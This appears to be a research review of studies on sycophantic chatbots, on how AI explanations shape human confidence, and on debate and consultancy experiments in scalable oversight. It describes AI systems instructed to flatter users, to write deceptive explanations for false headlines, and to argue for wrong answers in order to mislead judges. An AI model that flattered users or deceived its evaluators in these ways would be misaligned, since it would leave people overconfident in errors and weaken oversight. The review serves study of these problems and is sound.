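In political conversations, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots that validated people's views with chatbots that challenged them (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people consider personal conflicts, either imagined or from their own lives, and gave them replies that took their side or did not (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied discovery by having people look for a hidden rule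 about numbers with a chatbot's help (*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*).

The other two studies compared an ordinary chatbot with a deliberately sycophantic one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 398 people discussed policies or revised emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to be objective, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) examined economic decisions, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. Its 1,500 participants made some decisions with an ordinary chatbot, some with a more sycophantic one and some without a chatbot.

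| Study | Ratings of the AI | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | People preferred the sycophantic chatbots | Not measured, as the questions were political | Rose with sycophantic chatbots and fell with disagreeable ones |
| Cheng and colleagues | Higher for sycophantic replies | In imagined conflicts, people moved further from a crowd's verdict | Belief in being right was 25% to 62% higher |
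| Batista and Griffiths | Not measured | 5.9% found the rule with the ordinary chatbot and 29.5% with random examples | Rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 with random examples |
| Naveed and Fain | Lowest for the objective version | Measured for the AI but not for the people | Average change was similar for all versions |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Lower for the more sycophantic chatbot than for the ordinary one | Better with the ordinary chatbot than with none | Higher with the ordinary chatbot than with none |

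People tend to prefer agreement to disagreement. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than replies that did not take their side. Naveed and Fain's participants gave the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. But this preference has limits. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Current models may already be about as agreeable as people want. Naveed and Fain's baseline sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

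Users liked the objective version less, and its greater accuracy is hard to see in ordinary testing. On neutral exam questions, all four of Naveed and Fain's versions scored between 53% and 54.3%. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. As the researchers point out, these scores and the user ratings come from different tasks, so they don't prove that people prefer wrong answers. Users may also have rated the objective version lower because of its manner. That version made no detectable difference to the quality of people's emails.

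The result that bears most directly on whether approval reveals false confidence is from Rathje and colleagues. They found that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but became more certain because of the one-sided facts. If so, ratings and certainty respond to different features of the same answer. A developer could cut out the flattery, watch ratings fall and conclude that the model had become more honest, while its selection of facts left users as sure as before. (The "overconfidence" in the paper's title refers partly to overplacement, since people also rated themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence.)

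Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a warm, human-like tone didn't significantly change how far sycophantic replies convinced people that they were in the right. They measured conviction on a seven-point scale of how right people felt, which can't be compared with a frequency. They also compared sycophantic replies with replies that disagreed, so their results don't show how either compares with no advice.

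Selected facts can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone thinks two rules for a set of three numbers are equally likely, "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two", and ten times as many sets fit the first rule as the second. If a chatbot draws its examples at random from the sets that fit the true rule, then 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the narrower rule. One example like this moves the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the narrower rule, and two move them to 100 to 1. But a chatbot that chooses examples because they fit the person's guess would have offered 8-10-12 under either rule, so the examples don't help tell the rules apart. The person reasoned correctly but wrongly assumed that the examples were drawn at random.

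Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Some people worked with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. Others got examples that the chatbot had chosen to fit their guess, examples chosen to contradict it, or random sets of even numbers. Every example in these three groups was a true instance of the rule. Among people who got examples chosen to fit their guess, 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect.

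There is reason for some caution about the size of these effects. People shown deliberately confirming examples did not find the rule significantly less often than people shown contradicting ones, only 14.1% of whom found it. About 16% of people shown random examples left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those shown confirming ones. Batista and Griffiths also compare changes in confidence, which do not show how well calibrated each group was at the end. People who saw random examples found the rule most often but lost nearly 57 points of confidence, so some may have become too doubtful.

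None of the five studies found ratings and confidence rising while the same people's accuracy fell. Only Conlon and Schwardmann measured all three in the same people, and their results are the most reassuring. Their ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet on questions with right answers, it improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and their confidence rose by 0.14. People therefore had some reason to feel more confident, but the two figures are in different units, so we can't tell from them whether calibration got better or worse.

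### In defence of approval

Approval is easy to collect. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only ten minutes per rating, even for whole programs, and they didn't need an answer key. Measuring calibration requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for much of what people want from a chatbot. If someone asks for a funnier wedding speech or a politer complaint, their own opinion of the result is close to being the standard of success. Naveed and Fain's participants may have had a good reason to mark down an assistant they found less respectful, since it didn't help them write better emails.

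When a question has a right answer, approval often favours it. Reward models favoured the correction on most of Shapira and colleagues' questions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people asked for AI help on the decisions where they later found it more useful, but were no more likely to ask where it pushed them further towards their initial leaning. They were also somewhat less interested in using the more sycophantic chatbot again. Of the 249 experts the researchers asked to predict the results, 82% wrongly expected AI advice to push people further towards their initial leaning.

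Approval can also become a better guide to quality when raters have more time, know more about the subject or use tools such as automatic tests and AI critics. Researchers have also tried having AI systems debate each other in front of raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because the people asking share the mistake in the question. This idea is untested but would be easy to test, and it fits Chandna and colleagues' distinction between learning from users and learning from paid raters.

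These improvements reduce the number of errors that raters miss, but training then favours the errors they still miss. More effort of the same kind may not help. Wen and colleagues' programmers worked slightly harder on the later model's programs and still made more mistakes, because the programs had become good at passing the kind of tests they wrote. A developer also can't tell from approval alone whether better conditions have helped enough. If approval falls after raters get more time, they may be catching more errors or may have become fussier, and the developer can find out which only by using a sample of outputs with known answers.

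### Would the false positive rate be enough?

Once a developer has such a sample, the simplest measure is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve. This false positive rate is the most dependable result in Wen and colleagues' study because it can be calculated from verdicts alone, which avoids the difficulty of getting honest probabilities. It may be all that a developer needs for training. If raters only mark answers as right or wrong, a false approval damages the data equally whether the rater was hesitant or certain.

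Evaluator false confidence should be reported alongside how many correct outputs evaluators approve, because evaluators who became more lenient about everything would also approve more wrong outputs. The second figure distinguishes general leniency from a reduced ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues' overall error rates help make the same distinction. The reading model's answers were right about half the time both before and after training on Chatbot Arena votes, so evaluators who had become equally lenient towards right and wrong answers would have gained about as many right verdicts as they lost. Instead, their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points, so they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

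The false positive rate is less adequate for people who use the answers, because it treats every wrong approval alike. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points for those who saw confirming examples and fell by 15.8 points for those who saw contradicting ones. Everyone in both groups was wrong, so their error rates were identical, but the first group had a reason to stop looking and the second had a reason to continue. The false positive rate also leaves out wrong rejections, such as when a patient confidently rejects a correct diagnosis.

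Developers could get some of this information, without treating people's ratings as exact probabilities, by reporting how many wrong outputs evaluators approve with the highest confidence as well as how many they approve in total. In Wen and colleagues' study, the false positive rate rose by similar amounts in both tasks, about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming, but the confidence ratings suggest a difference. Evaluators in the reading task increasingly approved wrong answers with certainty, while programmers more often approved them with 75% confidence. The programmers' doubt is fairly believable because claiming certainty would have paid them more.

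## Why a model's accuracy does not settle what people come to believe

A developer with an answer key can also measure the model's accuracy without evaluators. According to the third premise, accuracy can't reveal false confidence. The most direct way to test this is to keep the answers the same, change the words around them, and see whether people's confidence changes.

### One answer in several wordings

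*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to each option. For short written answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not these probabilities, and then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

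The paper defines two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between people's confidence and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's separate correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

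In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers shown with the models' default explanations. The "matched wording" rows come from later experiments.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Expected calibration error, people, default wording | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
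| Expected calibration error, people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people, default wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People were much too sure of the multiple-choice answers. With the short answers the calibration gap nearly closed, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three.

The second experiment used nine explanations for each answer. Each began with the model's level of certainty (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and came in one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third kind gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words. Each of the 179 participants saw one version per question. Their confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty or length, but the extra length did not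 help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when only the answer and certainty were given.

The model's accuracy can't explain these differences, because the same answers appeared in every style. But one of the paper's sample explanations, a short and hedged one, changed more than the wording. It ends by naming a different answer as the correct one, which would give readers a better reason than tone to be less confident.

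Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model's prose sounds more confident than the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may produce overly convincing ones. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, it may continue with text that makes that answer look likely.

They also estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" reserved for answers to which the model gave a low probability (the matched wording in the table). They did this without a new trial, by keeping the ratings where wording and probability happened to match, discarding the rest, and choosing the cut-offs that gave the best scores on those same ratings. Choosing the cut-offs this way makes the result look better than it should, although for GPT-3.5 the average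 over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the default explanations.

Participants had learned when to doubt the model, but better calibration did not give them better answers. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

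The choice of questions inflates some of these errors. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment. A reader who sensibly expected 85% would have looked 22 points too sure. The discrimination gap is less open to this objection, since AUC does not depend on how many of the answers are wrong. (The selection did lower the model's own AUC, from 0.85 to 0.78.)

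### The same wrong label with a reason attached

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) kept the AI's error the same and varied whether an explanation came with it. The paper is the published version of the 2024 study of false headlines, so the two should not count as separate evidence. Participants rated headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their ratings. The study collected 11,780 ratings from 589 people. Some saw only the label "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason for it, written by GPT-3.

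On a scale from 1 to 5, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. With true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The AI's error count would be the same with or without the explanations. If 1 means a probability of 0% and 5 means 100%, the explanations shifted belief by 8 percentage points for false headlines and 18 for true ones. This conversion is rough because participants were not asked for probabilities.

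Readers responded to the logic of an explanation, not just to its presence. The researchers checked whether each explanation, if true, would support its label. For false headlines, explanations that failed this check produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than those that passed, about as much as explanations had added on average. People seem to have noticed bad logic but been unable to check facts. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not clearly protect them, and people who thought they knew the topic believed false headlines more when a deceptive explanation came with them.

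These explanations were probably more convincing than a typical model error of the time, because the researchers generated several for each headline and kept the most relevant, as a propagandist would. GPT-3 is also old, and newer models make fewer mistakes but can give more convincing arguments for them.

Presentation can also make the same model safer to consult. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several displays of one fact-checking assistant on claims where the model's confidence was low. One display showed only the evidence the assistant had found, alongside search results. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the model had judged correctly, and made no reliable difference on claims the model had misjudged (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). Other displays helped more when the model was right but did more harm when it was wrong, and brought no overall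 gain. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the assistant's accuracy alone.

### Higher scores and the same overestimate

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises an experiment in which accuracy rose but people overestimated their performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants solved 12.98 on average but thought they had solved 16.50. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked unaided had averaged 9.45. The gain and the overestimate were both about 3.5 points, although the paper rounds them to three and four.

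People in the earlier sample had not been offered money for judging their own scores accurately. A second study offered this to all participants and included its own group without AI.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence when right (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
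| Confidence when wrong (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by no more than people without it. When confidence in right and wrong answers is weighted by how often people gave each, the average is 85 for people with ChatGPT, who solved 67% of the problems, and 75 for people without it, who solved 49%. This suggests that false confidence was lower with ChatGPT, at about 18 points rather than 27. People rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", so these figures are not exact probabilities. People with ChatGPT made fewer mistakes, but they were almost 10 points more confident in their wrong answers.

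Much of the overestimate may have come from participants overrating ChatGPT. In the first study, they thought it would have solved between 17 and 18 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking its answer.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that the evidence contradicts popular accounts that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues did report that the effect disappeared with ChatGPT. Their statistical model has a noise term that exceeds 1 when weaker performers are worse judges of themselves. This term was 1.78 in the earlier unaided sample and 1.01 with ChatGPT. In the second study, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. The raw scores still showed a weaker version of the pattern. In the first study,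 the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

The critique describes the gap between actual and estimated scores as widening with AI, but the second study's comparison group contradicts this. The Dunning-Kruger effect may not be real among unaided people either. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala argue, as reported in The Psychologist, that it is a statistical artefact, because the typical study uses the same test to sort people into weak and strong performers and to judge their self-assessments. People who score low through bad luck land in the weak group and, for the same reason, seem to have overestimated themselves.

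Not everyone who uses an AI overestimates how well they will do. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a final six-question test, and every group guessed too low. The group that had only an AI underestimated its score by 0.53 questions and the group without an AI by 0.93, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant.

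### Calibrating a model and calibrating a person

A calibrated classifier that is right about 94% of the time should have an average confidence of about 94%. A novice who classifies the same images correctly 70% of the time should be about 70% confident. If the novice keeps making their own judgements but picks up the classifier's level of confidence, they will have about 24 percentage points of false confidence. If they adopt the classifier's answers, they should be about 94% confident. The right level of confidence depends on whose judgement the person is using, which the model's calibration does not determine.

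Hegeman and colleagues tested this with their blood cell classifier in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*. The classifier was unusually cautious because its developers had trained it to predict the probabilities that skilled human annotators gave. Its reliability score was 0.036, where lower is better. A statistical correction reduced this to 0.005 by pushing the probabilities towards 0% and 100%, so that more than 80% of the images had ratings of at most 10% or at least 90%.

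Only one of the three groups of novices, the one that saw the cautious probabilities, was better calibrated when later working alone. That group's reliability of about 0.041 was close to that of the display. The corrected probabilities described the classifier better, but they gave novices who were already overconfident no example of doubt to follow.

Improving the model further would not have helped. A perfect classifier that was also perfectly calibrated would output only 0% or 100%, which amounts to giving people the right answers. Earlier research cited in the paper found that such feedback does not improve their calibration.

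A cautious display is not better for every purpose. The researchers cite evidence that people using an AI can make more accurate decisions when it overstates its certainty, because they trust it more. They also say that their result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's confidence. They suggest keeping the true probability available and labeling any version adjusted for teaching. The experiment tested only one task and one classifier, so the result may not apply to others.

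### The case that better models will solve the problem

A model's accuracy limits how much false confidence its answers can create, because nobody can be more than 100% sure. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 99% of the time can have at most one percentage point of false confidence in those answers, however persuasive the model is. For a model that is right 63% of the time, like GPT-4o mini on the selected trivia questions, the limit is 37 points. As models become more accurate, the limit falls, and more of the confidence that their fluent answers inspire is justified.

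A defender of accuracy can also accept that people grow careless and still argue that a more accurate model leaves them better off. Suppose an older model got 20 answers in 100 wrong, and its user noticed half of the errors and accepted the other 10. A newer model gets 5 wrong, and the user has stopped checking. The user's judgement is now worse, but they accept 5 errors instead of 10.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices who could use language models were more confident throughout than those who could not, but were also better calibrated. When they reported 100% confidence, novices with models scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for those without, so both groups were still very overconfident. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 1.7% of the time. They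 missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI, so relying on it too little was the bigger problem.

The ceiling applies only to answers that people take from the model, not to how sure they become of their own judgements. People's confidence moves towards that of an AI they work with. A highly accurate, well-calibrated model will assign near-certainty to nearly all its answers, and that level of confidence is a poor guide to how sure its users should be when working without it.

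### Rare errors and uneven ones

One percentage point of false confidence can be enough to do harm if mistakes are expensive. Suppose that using an answer without checking it saves £1 of effort if it is right and costs £200 if it is wrong. Skipping the check is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 99.5% sure of the answer. If the model is right 99% of the time, a well-calibrated user would check, but a user who felt certain would not, and would lose about £1 per answer on average. If the model were right 99.9% of the time, the same user would gain about 80p per answer. Whether accuracy is enough depends on whether error rates fall faster than the cost of each error rises. That cost may well rise, because people tend to give more important work to a tool that has served them well.

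An average also hides where a model is weak. Suppose 90% of a user's questions are on subjects where the model is right 99% of the time, and the rest are on subjects where it is right 70% of the time. The model is right 96% of the time overall, and the user is 96% confident in every answer, so their overall calibration error is zero. Yet on the weaker subjects they have 26 points of false confidence, which neither the model's overall accuracy nor the user's overall calibration shows.

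A model's answers could include warnings when they are likely to be wrong, but those warnings tend to be least dependable in such cases. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, although larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated.

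People can sometimes tell when a model is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. With one form of assistance, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The wrong suggestions did not reduce accuracy below what people managed unaided, so people would probably have got many of these questions wrong anyway. But a 16-point difference is small when the model is wrong more often than not.

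People also judge whether an AI is right by less reliable signs than they could use. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the quality of an explanation's reasoning helped predict whether the AI was right, but people's trust followed surface features such as quotations. Agreement also misled them. When one AI had confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that appropriate reliance requires people to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, not merely comply with an accurate system. That seems too strict for a subject where the model is nearly always right and the user knows little. Steyvers and colleagues' participants did worse when they overrode the model. Being able to tell good advice from bad becomes valuable when the user moves, perhaps without noticing, to a subject where the model is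 much less accurate.

Benchmark averages don't provide the facts needed to settle this dispute. One is how often models are wrong on the questions people actually ask, broken down by subject and by how serious a mistake would be. If errors on the high-stakes questions are disappearing as fast as the rest, the defender of accuracy is largely right about the answers people take from models. Another is whether people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Researchers could find this out by following the same users through several generations of a model.

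The most useful evidence is how far people's confidence drops when the model is wrong. A large drop would mean that users notice which subjects the model is weak in, so its uneven reliability would matter much less. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, confidence with ChatGPT dropped by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, even though people got a third of the problems wrong.

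## Evaluator calibration in experiments on AI debate and oversight

Safety researchers expect AI systems to know far more than the people who check their work. They call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, and they study it by asking people to judge advisers who have information the judges lack. These experiments are well suited to measuring false confidence because the judges usually state probabilities, the researchers know the right answers, and an adviser is often trying to mislead the judges.

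### Two ways to question an expert

In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. If refuting a lie is easier than defending one, the adviser with the true answer should tend to win, and a system trained to win debates should learn to be honest.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who must argue for a randomly chosen answer and is therefore wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person with nobody else to ask rates an expert who may only sound right.

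The judges had to answer hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The advisers had the whole story, which averaged about 28,000 characters. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge assigned a probability to each of two answers at the start and after every round, and decided when to stop. Because the stories were fiction, judges had little information beyond what the advisers gave them. In 91% of debates, their starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

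### Confident errors under a logarithmic score

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, with no bonus for being right, and ranked them on a leaderboard by their average score. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each additional round the judge requested. This penalized confident errors heavily. A judge who raised their probability on an answer from 90% to 99% gained 0.14 if the answer was right and lost 3.3 if it was wrong.

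The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and debaters. In some sessions GPT-4, then a leading model, replaced the human advisers.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
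| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human advisers, judges were more accurate and better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. Chance inflates the calibration error in both settings, but the smaller number of consultancies explains little of the difference. Perfectly calibrated judges whose confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100% would show an error of about 0.06 over 154 debates and 0.07 over 96 consultancies.

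The judges of human consultants were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% and stopping at once. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only 0.15 to 0.2 of that, so without it they would still have scored about −1.05. Their confident errors cancelled out the benefit of being right so often. If they had said 74% every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty.

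Judges who reported more than 90% confidence were overconfident in every condition. In human debates, judges who finished with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Judges learned the right answer after every session and were ranked using a proper scoring rule, but this was not enough to eliminate overconfidence above 90%. Haste contributed to this overconfidence. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could reply.

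The comparison was confounded because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed in between. Judges had more practice by June, so any effect of practice should have favored consultancy.

When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were about as accurate in consultancy as in debate, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 also repeated itself often, and 35% of the quoted text in its debates had already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates.

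### Better AI advisers and uneven judges

A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear difference between debate and consultancy with AI advisers. The experiment used a newer version of GPT-4 to write 16 candidate arguments each time, and a second model picked the most persuasive. On similar questions, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. Without any adviser, people were right 60% of the time.

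In tests with an AI judge, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. A consultant with a weak case can leave out the passage that would refute it, but an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to quote that passage. Human judges had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong. If persuasiveness affects human judges as it did the AI judge, the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy should widen as models become better at arguing.

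Khan and colleagues' judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, and in debates they were underconfident. The apparent conflict with the earlier study may partly reflect the rating scale, which stopped at 95%. A judge who was certain and always right would look 5 points underconfident, and no judge could report the near-certainty with which the earlier judges had made mistakes. The researchers had also cut the initial 30 judges to 21, keeping those who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well.

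The judges' confidence was modest, and it also helped identify which verdicts were likely to be right. In debates where the judge only read a finished transcript, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right.

Averages can hide large differences between judges. In Michael and colleagues' study, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and the top half were each right at least 90% of the time. Khan and colleagues compared their 21 judges on accuracy, confidence and Brier score. Accuracy and Brier scores varied more between judges in consultancy than in debate, but the extra variation came from sessions in which the consultant was wrong. When the consultant was honest, they varied about as much as in debate.

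This suggests that some people resist a misleading adviser much better than others do, but part of the spread is luck. Each judge had only about 11 sessions with a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Even if every judge had a true accuracy of 70% in such sessions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. For debates, with about 23 per judge and a true accuracy of 88%, the standard deviation would be about 7 points. A developer trying to identify the judges least prone to false confidence would need many more sessions from each. It is easier to pool the verdicts of several judges. When Khan and colleagues did this for people judging the same debate question, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%.

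### Before and after an argument about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a subject they already had firm views about, unlike judges of an unfamiliar story, who have no opinion to defend. Half of the 68 American participants held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. One claim they judged was that home-made cloth masks stop fewer airborne germs than surgical masks do.

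Judges said whether a claim was true and how confident they were from 0 to 100. They answered again after three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, which had instructions to put winning ahead of complete honesty. The advisers could cite reliable and unreliable websites, and judges saw only what the advisers chose to tell them. There were 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two.

This is the clearest before-and-after measurement of evaluators' calibration in the research on oversight. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. But a Brier score also improves when people are right more often, so the effects of accuracy and calibration have to be separated.

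Murphy's three terms of the Brier score allow a partial answer. Because these judges rated confidence in their own verdicts, the uncertainty term is their accuracy multiplied by one minus their accuracy. The rest of the score is reliability minus resolution. Reliability measures how far the judges' confidence was from the share of verdicts that were right, and resolution measures how well their confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

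| | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |
| Reliability minus resolution | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

Debate improved the Brier score, lowering it by 0.041. More than half of that improvement (0.023) came from better accuracy rather than calibration, and the other 0.018 came from better use of confidence. Consultancy worsened the score by 0.069. Accuracy barely changed and accounted for only 0.003 of this. The other 0.066 came from confidence that matched the rate of correct verdicts less well, separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones less well, or both.

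The published averages can't separate those two faults, but they do put a minimum on reliability. Resolution can't be negative, so reliability after consultancy was at least 0.095, which is the score if confidence and accuracy differ by 31 points at every confidence level. The minimum after debate was 0.021, which corresponds to a gap of about 15 points.

Rahman and colleagues also report that among judges with mainstream beliefs who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate. Debate was less harmful, but it still left these judges surer of their mistakes. Judges overall were overconfident after both procedures, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

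The rating scale may have made debate look better than it was. Someone choosing between "true" and "false" can't sensibly be less than 50% sure of their choice, yet the scale went down to 0. A judge who put the slider at 20 to mean "I'm guessing" would be scored as 80% sure of being wrong. If an argument moved that judge to 60, the Brier score could improve even if their judgement hadn't. The same flaw should have made consultancy look better too, so it can't explain why consultancy made the score worse.

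The order of the sessions is a bigger weakness. All the judges did consultancy first. The researchers then invited 51 of them back for debate, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges began both sets of sessions with similar accuracy and Brier scores, so the chosen judges did not know noticeably more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at using arguments, and they had practised. Randomly assigning judges to consultancy or debate would have removed this doubt.

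Consultancy also lowered accuracy only among the half of the judges with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to about 56%. Among the sceptics, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups.

Then there is the objection from artificial error rates, since the consultant was wrong in about half of the sessions. Michael and colleagues' judges had good reason to expect this, having played the consultant themselves. Rahman and colleagues' judges may have expected something closer to an ordinary chatbot. The published results allow a rough correction. Judges ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If the consultant is right on a share $a$ of the claims, then

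$$\text{accuracy} = 0.84\,a + 0.37\,(1-a)$$

With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, judges would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 70% after debate. Debate leads to more accurate judgments only if the consultant is right less than about 70% of the time. This assumes that judges would treat a more reliable consultant as they treated the one in the experiment.

### Research that reassures

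In open consultancy, an AI is free to give the answer it thinks is right, much as in ordinary use of a chatbot. This arrangement is hard to improve on. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight procedure than with open consultancy from a frontier model, and their own attempts to improve on it also failed.

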